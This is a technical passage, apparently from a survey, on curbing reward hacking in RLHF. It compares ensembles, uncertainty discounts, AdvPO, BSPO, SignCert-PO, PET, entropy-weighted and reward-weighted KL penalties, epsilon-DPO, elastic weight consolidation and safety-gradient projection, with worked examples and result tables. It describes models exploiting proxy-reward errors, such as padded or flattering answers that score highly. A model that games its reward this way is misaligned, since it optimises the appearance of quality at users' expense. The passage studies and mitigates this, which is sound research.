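Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer and a joking answer with probability 50% each. The reward model scores them 0 and 1, but it was trained on few jokes, so its score for the joking answer is doubtful. At $\beta=0.5$, ordinary training raises the probability of the joking answer to 88%. A penalty ten times as strong on that answer, in the repaired form that is smallest at the reference model, raises it only to 60%, but no penalty weight takes it below 50%. Subtracting 1 from the doubtful score leaves the probability at 50%, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 12%.

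The discount of 2 is a much larger bet than the heavier penalty. If the joke is really worth 1, the average true reward falls from 0.50 under the reference model to 0.12. If the joke is really worth −1, the average rises from −0.50 to −0.12. The tenfold penalty changes the average by only 0.10 in either case. (The variance-weighted penalty could also push a response below its starting probability, but only through the discount hidden in its original form.)

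A discount leaves $\beta$ the same for every response, so it can reduce the forgone gain only indirectly, by preventing enough reward hacking that the developer can lower $\beta$ everywhere.

### Three rules for combining reward models

To decide how much to subtract, a developer can train several reward models and see how far their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of a response:

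- the mean, $\bar R$
- the worst case, $\min_i R_i$
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\bar R-\lambda s^2$

The mean is not cautious, since one model that badly overrates a response still raises the response's average score. The worst case is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but it can be too pessimistic. The variance rule lets the developer choose how cautious to be by setting $\lambda$.

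Suppose five reward models all give the plain answer a score of 1. Four of them give the joking answer 3, and the fifth gives it −2. The joking answer's mean score is 2, so the first rule selects it. Its worst score is −2, so the second rule selects the plain answer. The variance of its scores is 4, so the third rule selects the joking answer only if $\lambda$ is below 0.25.

### One formula behind the rules

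Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p(r)$, and imagine an opponent who can replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$. The opponent pays for the change in KL divergence, so the developer should count on

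$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

This is the training objective with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form. The opponent tilts $p$ toward low rewards, $Q\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and substituting this back gives

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, changes are too expensive for the opponent and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $\beta$ approaches zero, the opponent puts all probability on the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the worst score. If $p$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and so

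$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

That is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions it is an approximation, and it can be a poor one. For the joking answer with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the two versions give:

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

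At $\beta=0.1$ the approximation is far below the lowest score from any of the five models. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default, because a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

The formula uses one $\beta$ for both the penalty on the language model and the penalty on the opponent. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that the two numbers need not be equal. When they are equal, a lighter penalty on the language model brings a larger discount. For example, suppose a joking answer has a mean score of 1 and a variance of 1, and the plain answer again scores 0. The joking answer's probability rises from 50% to 62% at $\beta=1$, stays at 50% at $\beta=0.5$, and falls to 2% at $\beta=0.25$, so the doubtful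 answer becomes rarer as the developer relaxes the penalty. At $\beta=0.01$, a common strength for language models, the tied value of $\lambda$ is 50. When Coste and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ freely for best-of-$n$ sampling, 0.5 worked best.

Uncertainty does not by itself require a discount. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ in the Gaussian case, by averaging over the unknown reward inside the formula for the optimum instead of imagining an opponent. A developer who cared only about the average true reward, and whose estimates were right on average for each response, would use the mean. The practical reason for a discount is that training selects for high scores, which are more likely to be overestimates than scores in general.

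### How much lighter the penalty can be

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with the gold-model method. They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

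In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved on the average single reward model's final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to reward hacking, but the two cautious rules did not.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold reward. Discounting the reward therefore allowed a uniform penalty one-twentieth as strong, and a developer would need a weaker penalty to recover some of the forgone gain.

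The twentyfold difference somewhat overstates the benefit. Coste and colleagues also looked for the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. That penalty was 0.01 for a single reward model too, even though it did not fully prevent the hacking. A developer who tunes $\beta$ for the final result would therefore use about the same penalty with or without the ensemble. The cautious ensembles still did better at that penalty, so part of their advantage comes from discouraging the wrong responses rather than from permitting a lighter penalty.

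These ensembles are also known to miss some errors, because models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. Keeping several reward models loaded takes a lot of memory, so other researchers have looked for a measure of doubt that needs only one.

### Measuring doubt with a single reward model

In a typical reward model, the head multiplies a list of features $e(x,y)$ from the rest of the network by weights $\phi$ to produce the score. In 2024 Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed to measure the uncertainty of a score as

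$$b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all responses in the reward model's training data, $b$ sets the width of the confidence region and $\lambda$ here is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible. As in the bound by Zhu and colleagues, features that varied little in the data get large uncertainty. If $\lambda=1$ and the squared values of one feature add up to 99 in the data, a response with a value of 1 on that feature alone has an uncertainty of $0.1b$. On a feature that never appeared in the data, the same value gives an uncertainty of $b$.

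In a test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, this measure rose with the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Disagreement among an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap much less well, and on summaries it was negatively correlated with the gap. An ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models did about as well as the new measure but needed far more memory.

Zhang and colleagues did not subtract this uncertainty from each score separately. Their method, AdvPO, looks for a single set of head weights within the confidence region that makes the language model's average advantage over some reference answers as small as possible. It then trains the language model against those weights. Let $g$ be the average features of the model's responses minus the average features of the reference answers. The effective reward is then

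$$\hat\phi^\top e(x,y)-b\,\frac{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}} .$$

AdvPO is provably less pessimistic than assuming a separate worst case for every response. Suppose the reward model may score length inaccurately, and half of the language model's answers are longer than the reference answers while half are shorter by the same amount. Separate discounts would lower the scores of both kinds. But no single error about length can overrate both, and since the average length matches the reference, AdvPO makes no correction for length.

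With human preferences as training data, evaluators preferred AdvPO's summaries to ordinary PPO's in 75% of cases and PPO's in 18%. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 31% and 20%. Much of the gain on summaries probably comes from the reference answers, which were good on that dataset. Ordinary PPO lost by only 55% to 39% when it also used them, and AdvPO without them lost to full AdvPO by 74% to 17%. The comparison with separate discounts has the same weakness, because that version did not use reference answers.

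Another way to use a single reward model is to discount only responses unlike its training data and leave all other scores alone. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, BSPO. Its reward model also predicts the next token, which it learns to do from the responses in the preference data. BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to any token the language model chooses that this predictor rules out as unsupported. In the paper's experiments, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when they did not.

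BSPO is designed to avoid forgone gain. Within the region that the data support, the theory gives every choice the same value as ordinary training, so the model can move far from the reference as long as it stays inside that region. In the experiments, the gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where it had already started to decline in runs with an ordinary KL penalty. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar responses. Familiar praise that labellers liked would not be discounted, and an unusual but correct proof might receive the minimum value.

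### Whether a shared worst case is uniform again

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that methods like AdvPO bring back uniform caution in another form. Its Lemma 4.3 considers an opponent who can move the head weights $w$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any direction and must use the same change for every response. If $h$ denotes a response's features, the worst case for the average reward is

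$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[h]\big\| .$$

The correction depends only on the average features, so it doesn't reflect which scores are reliable. A response whose ranking is nearly certain can get the same correction as one whose ranking would reverse if the reward model changed slightly.

The objection is partly right. The lemma's corrections differ in size between responses, each in proportion to how far the response's features point along the average, but they all share one direction. The lemma's opponent can also move the weights equally far in every direction, whereas AdvPO's can move them further in directions where data are sparse, so AdvPO is not uniform in the sense that a KL penalty is. But it corrects only one combination of features at a time. If long answers and joking answers are doubtful for unrelated reasons, a single worst-case correction has to be a compromise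 between them.

Using a separate opponent for each response also has a drawback, because the opponents can assume errors that contradict each other, as in the example with long and short answers. The paper acknowledges that its method, which uses separate opponents, is more conservative than one with a shared opponent would be.

### Weighting each update by how easily its sign flips

That method is called SignCert-PO, and it discounts the training update instead of the reward. It builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not rescale the advantages within a group of $K$ responses:

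$$A_j=r_j-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k .$$

A small error in the size of an advantage matters little, but an error in its sign moves the model in the wrong direction.

The next step is to find the smallest change in the reward model that would flip the sign. If the head weights change by $v$, the advantage changes by $v\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. The most damaging change points along $h_j-\bar h$, so the sign flips once the change reaches the length

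$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

This radius is small if the response scored close to the average or if its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by

$$\rho_j=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores two responses equally far above average, so both have an advantage of 1. The first response's features are at distance 2 from the average and the second's are at distance 10. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the weights are 0.6 and −1, so training still reinforces the first response but suppresses the second.

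For a response that scored below average, the rule adds $\varepsilon\|h_j-\bar h\|$ to the advantage instead of subtracting it, so training can make the response more likely if its low score is doubtful. An ensemble discount would lower the score further. A negative weight reverses the update that ordinary training would make. SignCert-PO sets $\varepsilon$ separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the responses get negative weights, and in its best setting for Pythia 1B that share was 40%.

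A correction to the advantage comes too late for one kind of error. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example in which four responses answer a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives a good, short answer 8 points and a padded one 20, and the group's average is 9. The good answer therefore falls below average, and training makes it rarer. SignCert-PO could reduce or reverse the push behind the padded answer, but the 20 points would still be part of the average. If the developer first discounted the padded answer's score to 4, the average would fall to 5 and the good answer would be above it. (Pan and colleagues' own method trains the reward model to predict a range of plausible rewards and gives less weight to responses with a wide range.)

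### How the methods compare

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the methods on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the reference response. The ensemble had three members and discounted the reward in proportion to the standard deviation of their scores.

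| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
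| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The largest difference is on Pythia 1B, where SignCert-PO scored 60.0%, AdvPO 47.0% and plain Dr. GRPO 21.0%. Two other judges, including one from an unrelated model family, also ranked SignCert-PO well above Dr. GRPO. But Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% during training and then declined, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Most of the 39-point final gap therefore comes from avoiding that late decline, and a developer who stopped Dr. GRPO at its peak would have ended up only about six points below SignCert-PO's best score.

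Much of the benefit seems to come from the size of the advantage rather than the features. Setting the weights by advantage size alone still gave a win rate of 54.3%, which is 85% of the way from plain training to SignCert-PO. In both versions, the responses with the lowest weights were mainly those that scored close to the average. A response wrongly scored far above the average would keep most of its weight unless its features were also unusual. SignCert-PO uses only the reward model and the sampled responses, so it has no independent way to detect such an error. Retraining the reward model on new responses does add information. It raised the win rate of plain training to 57.6%, and combining it with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%.

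The ensemble's results are hard to reconcile with those of Coste and colleagues. On TL;DR, the ensemble did worse than plain training with all four models, and with Pythia 1B it ended below the starting model. Larger reward models did not help. On AlpacaFarm, it did better than plain training with both models. The smaller number of members and the different form of the discount may explain some of this, but a discount doesn't guarantee an improvement.

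Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR is the exception to SignCert-PO's lead. BSPO's win rate was 78.3%, while SignCert-PO's was 66.0%, slightly below plain training. The reward model was more accurate here, agreeing with the gold model on an average of 65.8% of comparisons during plain training, compared with 52.9% for Pythia 1B. Raising the share of reversed updates from 10% to 50% increased agreement from 67.1% to 71.7% but lowered the win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%. The added caution kept the model where its proxy was more reliable, but the discount, like an overly strong penalty, prevented some real improvement.

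BSPO's advantage did not carry over to the larger models. On Qwen2.5 3B it scored 63.1%, compared with 89.9% for plain training. The researchers ran BSPO only once on each larger model and wrote their own version because they found no public code. They also chose every method's settings by the gold win rate, so the comparison shows what each method can do when the developer has a good measure of true reward for tuning.

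### Whether a discount can replace the penalty

All of these runs kept a uniform KL penalty. A test on Pythia 1B varied the penalty's strength, $\beta$, to see whether SignCert-PO still needed it. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and gold reward than plain training with the same $\beta$. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both methods. The discount therefore widened the range of workable penalties, but some uniform penalty remained necessary.

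A very light penalty does not always cause a collapse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared five penalty strengths between 0.1 and 0.002 in an online version of DPO, and the smallest gave the highest gold rating. However, the models in that test stayed close to the reference, with an estimated divergence below 1, and $\beta$ values in DPO and GRPO are not directly comparable.

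Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that a suitable discount makes the penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, builds the discount into the reward model by fine-tuning it on its own likely mistakes. In each round, the current reward model selects the highest-scoring of 64 responses from a starting model. Fine-tuning then lowers the scores of the selected responses relative to ordinary ones, while a second term keeps the reward model consistent with the human preferences in the data. High scores should therefore fall unless those preferences support them.

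They then trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with PPO, using the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, each with and without a KL penalty. The table shows the share of summaries that a language-model judge preferred to the human-written ones, and the final divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | Divergence | Win rate without penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
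| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by 4.8 points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism. If that drop is not noise, it measures fairly directly how much gain the penalty prevented, because the discount had already prevented most of the hacking.

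The pessimistic reward without a KL penalty did only slightly better than an ordinary reward with one, scoring 40.8% against 40.2%. On this measure, the discount replaced the penalty but recovered almost none of the performance lost to the penalty. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and PPO with a penalty scored 91.8. A KL penalty also protects fluency and variety, but this score measures only sentiment, so it would miss any loss of them.

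The SignCert-PO sweep used the same base model and dataset as the PET experiment, and even a penalty of 0.001 was too weak, so some discounts still need a penalty. This doesn't refute the claim about PET, because the two experiments used different training algorithms, reward-model data and judges. The methods also differ. SignCert-PO leaves the reward model's overestimates in place and reweights the responses in each batch, whereas PET searches for overestimates and lowers them before training starts.

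PET's success may also not hold in other runs. Choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model that produced them, so PET searched for the reward model's mistakes only within that range. Its theoretical guarantee likewise covers selection among sampled responses, not PPO. Without a penalty, PPO ended at a divergence of 114, far outside the region where PET had corrected the reward model. A longer run could find overestimated rewards there that the fine-tuning never corrected, and the objective would have no penalty to keep the model from exploiting them.

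## Penalties weighted by something other than proxy accuracy

Many penalties vary in strength across tokens, responses or weights without using any estimate of the reward's accuracy. Some depend on how confident the reference model is, others on whether the model agrees with a preference label, how high the reward is, or how much a previously learned skill relies on a weight. Any of these weightings can happen to match the reward's accuracy in a particular run, as DeepSeek-AI's lighter penalty for mathematics may have done.

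### The reference model's confidence

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, relax the penalty wherever the reference model is unsure what comes next. They multiply the KL penalty on each token by

$$w(s)=\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H(s)}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

where $H(s)$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction after the text $s$, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy. The fraction, which they call certainty, is 1 for a fully certain prediction and 0 when every token is equally likely. The weight depends only on the text so far, not on the token that follows, so the weighted penalty is never negative. It therefore contains no hidden bonus like the one in the variance-weighted penalty.

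They tested the method on addition. A small GPT-2 model learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step in a fixed format. It solved 98.9% of sums with two seven-digit numbers, 48.8% with two eight-digit numbers and none with two nine-digit numbers. When only one of the numbers had to be full length, it solved 100%, 69.0% and 0%. Failures typically began at a few "critical tokens", where the model either copied another digit or stopped as if the number were shorter. A mistake there always made the final answer wrong. The model's certainty at these tokens was about 0.13 lower than at the others.

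Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct eight-digit sums, using $k=150$. With this exponent, a certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.86, and a certainty of 0.87 gives a weight of less than a billionth. The method therefore removes the penalty at critical tokens and keeps most of it elsewhere. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens stayed high under the weighted penalty but kept falling back toward its starting level under the ordinary one.

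Vassoyan and colleagues show accuracy after this training only as curves. They describe the improvement as significant in the main comparison. In a test averaged over nine random seeds, they call it slight for exponents from 10 to 500, with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply at an exponent of 10,000.

The reward in this task was exact, so relaxing the penalty was safe at every token. Relaxing it would be harmful for the tutor's praise, because the reward model is confidently wrong there. If half of the reference model's answers open with praise, the first token is a fifty-fifty choice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the certainty at that token is 0.94, and $k=150$ cuts the penalty to about one twenty-thousandth of its full value.

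The reference model's confidence indicates where the reward model is accurate if the reward model's errors come from missing data and the reference model wrote the labelled responses. The data then contain many examples of each likely continuation where the reference model is uncertain, but few examples of alternatives where it is confident. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weight ignores overconfidence, so when the reference model is confident in a mistake, the policy being trained gets nearly the full penalty for correcting it.

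Other methods use entropy in similar ways but for different reasons. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) constrains low-entropy tokens more tightly than high-entropy ones because low-entropy tokens mostly carry facts and word endings, while high-entropy tokens mostly carry reasoning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also penalises changes at low-entropy tokens, but to stop the model's predictions from becoming too concentrated. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that making the choice of token less random hurt performance much more at high-entropy tokens than elsewhere, which supports the idea that these tokens are where a chain of reasoning branches. But entropy does not measure correctness because, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, low entropy means only that a model's own text is predictable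 to it.

*MGE-PO* shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of such weights. Its full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 45.4%. However, it used a base penalty of 0.001, while the comparison GRPO run used 0.04, and it also changed how training assigns credit and selects questions.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) does the opposite of Vassoyan and colleagues. It penalises changes most at the tokens it rates as most important, because those tokens dominate the learned reward and are therefore most open to hacking. Either choice can be right, depending on the reward. Loosening the penalty on decisive tokens is safe when the reward is exact, but when the reward is learned from preferences, an error at those tokens does the most damage. Neither weighting indicates which kind of reward the developer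 has.

### The individual preference pair

DPO normally uses one $\beta$ for every pair of preferred and rejected answers. For a given pair, let $z$ be the log of the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's under the trained model, and let $\gamma$ be the same quantity under the reference model. DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z-\gamma)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose ε-DPO, which chooses between three strengths for each pair: $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$, $\beta$ and $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$.

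The choice depends on how well models trained at these strengths would separate the two answers. Training them all would take too much compute, so ε-DPO estimates the models at the lower and higher $\beta$ by shifting the current model's next-token scores slightly away from the reference model's scores (for the lower $\beta$) or toward them (for the higher one). If $z$ rises steadily as $\beta$ falls, the pair gets the lower $\beta$, and if $z$ rises steadily as $\beta$ rises, the pair gets the higher one. Otherwise $\beta$ stays the same. After each step, the average $\beta$ across the batch becomes the new starting value.

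Apart from the rescaling that makes token probabilities add up to one, the estimated log-ratio at the lower strength is $z+\varepsilon(z-\gamma)$. The rule therefore lowers $\beta$ if training has already moved the model toward the preferred answer and raises it if the model has moved the other way. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that the pairs with raised $\beta$ are the ones that are confusing to the model.

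A higher $\beta$ in DPO can strengthen updates as well as make the model more cautious. When $z=\gamma$, the size of the update is proportional to $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ by 10% makes the update from that pair 10% larger, although a smaller shift is then enough to fit the pair. The larger update helps if the model disagrees with the label because it has missed something, such as a subtle arithmetic error, but it amplifies the mistake if the labeller clicked on the wrong answer.

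The table shows percentage win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two chat benchmarks. β-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for a whole batch at a time, and TR-DPO gradually moves the reference model toward the current one.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
| TR-DPO | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
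| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

β-DPO raises $\beta$ when the model strongly agrees with the labels, whereas ε-DPO lowers it, yet both beat ordinary DPO. Higher benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that either rule identifies reliable labels. ε-DPO's lead also varies by model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it raised the length-adjusted score from 26.8 to 35.6, but Arena-Hard only from 16.3 to 17.2. SimPO, a method with no reference model at all, scored 21.0 there.

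On a set of human-rated dialogues, Lee and colleagues also compared performance with KL divergence at four starting penalty strengths. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's, and it achieved results similar to TR-DPO's with less divergence. But ε-DPO also changes the average $\beta$ during training. Running ordinary DPO with the same average $\beta$ at each step would show how much of the benefit comes from treating pairs differently.

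### The size of the reward

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, make the penalty on each generated image proportional to its reward:

$$\hat\beta(x)=r(x)\,\beta_0,\qquad 0\le r(x)\le 1 .$$

An image that scores 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty, and an image with a perfect score gets all of it. The model can then change quickly where its images are poor while staying close to the pretrained model where they are good, which should make flaws in the reward harder to exploit late in training.

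There is a statistical argument for this. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The expected error of an image that scores $r$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(r-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. With $\tau^2=3$ and $\sigma^2=1$, an image that scores 2 points above average is overrated by 0.5 points on average, and one that scores 4 points above by 1 point. High scores therefore deserve more suspicion when the proxy is noisy.

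But how much to suspect a high score depends on $\sigma^2$, which can't be determined from the reward alone. If a program checks the tutor's arithmetic without error, then $\sigma^2=0$ and a high score contains no error. The rule would still apply the full penalty to correct answers and none to wrong ones. It would also treat the clear and flattering answers alike, because they have the same score. GARDO also penalizes mostly high-scoring images, but only when the scores from two other reward models differ from the original score, so it can leave an accurate high score unpenalized.

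The full method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.93, while PickScore rose from 22.34 to 22.48. When the reward was text accuracy, the method reached an accuracy of 0.92 and ImageReward stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT reached an accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81.

These results also depend on other parts of the method, including a slowly updated reference model separate from the model generating the training images. A test of the adaptive penalty alone showed faster training with only a minimal drop in image quality, but it did not show less hacking. Some of the speed probably comes from a weaker penalty overall. If the average reward rises from 0.63 to 0.93 during training, the average penalty strength rises from 63% to 93% of $\beta_0$. A uniform penalty that followed the same schedule would be a fairer comparison.

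Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, also weight a penalty by the size of the reward signal, but for a different purpose. Their penalty limits how far training moves a token's probability $\pi$ from its value $\pi_{\text{old}}$ under the version of the model that generated the response. For a token with advantage $A$, the objective is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,A-\frac{|A|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}-1\right)^2 .$$

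Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}+\delta$ for a positive advantage and $\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}-\delta$ for a negative one. The size of the advantage cancels out, so a token with an advantage of 2 stops at the same distance from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as one with 0.1. When Yao and colleagues removed the factor $|A|$ in two of their settings, accuracy fell and training became unstable. The factor partly protects against a reward that is too large but has the right sign, since inflating the advantage tenfold doesn't move the stopping point. If the sign is wrong, the token's target is still a full $\delta$ away in the wrong direction.

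### Importance to earlier skills

The oldest of these methods comes from research on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

$$L_B+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(F_1\delta_1^2+F_2\delta_2^2+\dots\big),$$

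where $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $\delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ since the end of task A, and $F_i$ is that weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, measured on task A. Weights that strongly affect the old behaviour are expensive to change, and the rest are cheap.

Because $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates a KL divergence, this is roughly a KL penalty on task A's inputs that ignores interactions between weights. It penalizes changes to some weights more than others, but it penalizes changes in the old behaviour fairly evenly. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it also penalizes changes in behaviour that the new training prompts don't elicit.

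On three versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order, a network with plain training forgot the first version as it learned the others. A uniform L2 penalty preserved much of the first but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. A weighted penalty, elastic weight consolidation, let the network learn the new versions and keep the old ones. On sets of ten Atari games, where a score of 10 meant human-level play on every game, plain training stayed below 1. The weighted penalty let one network learn several games, though it didn't match ten separate networks.

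Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that the method reduces forgetting but makes learning on new tasks slightly worse, though they didn't fully match the original accuracy. The L2 penalty can fail in either direction, depending on how strong the researcher makes it. In one of their set-ups, it allowed a large drop on the first task, the opposite of its failure in the original experiment.

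The importance estimates were only partly right. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game, noise concentrated on weights estimated to be unimportant did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect did as much harm as the concentrated noise, so the method underestimated the harm from some changes.

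Penalizing changes according to their importance to old skills can help when the new reward ignores an old skill that people still value. The proxy is flat in that direction, so protecting the skill corrects for the omission. In other cases, the penalty can be strong where the proxy is accurate and weak where it is not. Suppose the program-checked reward correctly favours a better method of long division. Elastic weight consolidation resists the change because it affects weights that matter for arithmetic. The weights that produce praise may matter little for any old task, so they can move freely even if the proxy overrates praise.

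### Projecting safety updates away from general ability

The safety-training method of Sun and colleagues, called OGPSA, removes part of each update instead of adding a penalty. It computes the gradient of the loss on small sets of general data, such as examples of helpful or truthful answers. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these gradients, and $g$ is the gradient of the safety loss, training uses

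$$\tilde g=g-UU^\top g .$$

To first order, a small step along the projected gradient $\tilde g$ leaves the general losses unchanged. This is like placing an infinite penalty on directions that matter for general ability and no penalty on the others. For example, if the safety gradient is $g=(3,4)$ and general ability depends only on the first axis, then $\tilde g=(0,4)$. The initial rate of progress on safety is the dot product of $g$ with the update direction, so it falls from $g\cdot g=25$ to $g\cdot\tilde g=16$.

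Sun and colleagues tested the models on six general benchmarks and four safety benchmarks. The table lists the alignment tax, which is the average drop in points on the general benchmarks, and then the average safety score. Before safety training, the average safety scores were 62.7 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 55.8 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model and training | Tax, ordinary | Tax, projected | Safety, ordinary | Safety, projected |
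|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 2.3 | 0.6 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama, DPO | 9.0 | 0.1 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama, supervised then DPO | 6.3 | 1.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen, supervised | 3.3 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen, DPO | 1.7 | 0.5 | 72.6 | 78.9 |
| Qwen, supervised then DPO | 5.1 | 1.9 | 88.4 | 87.8 |

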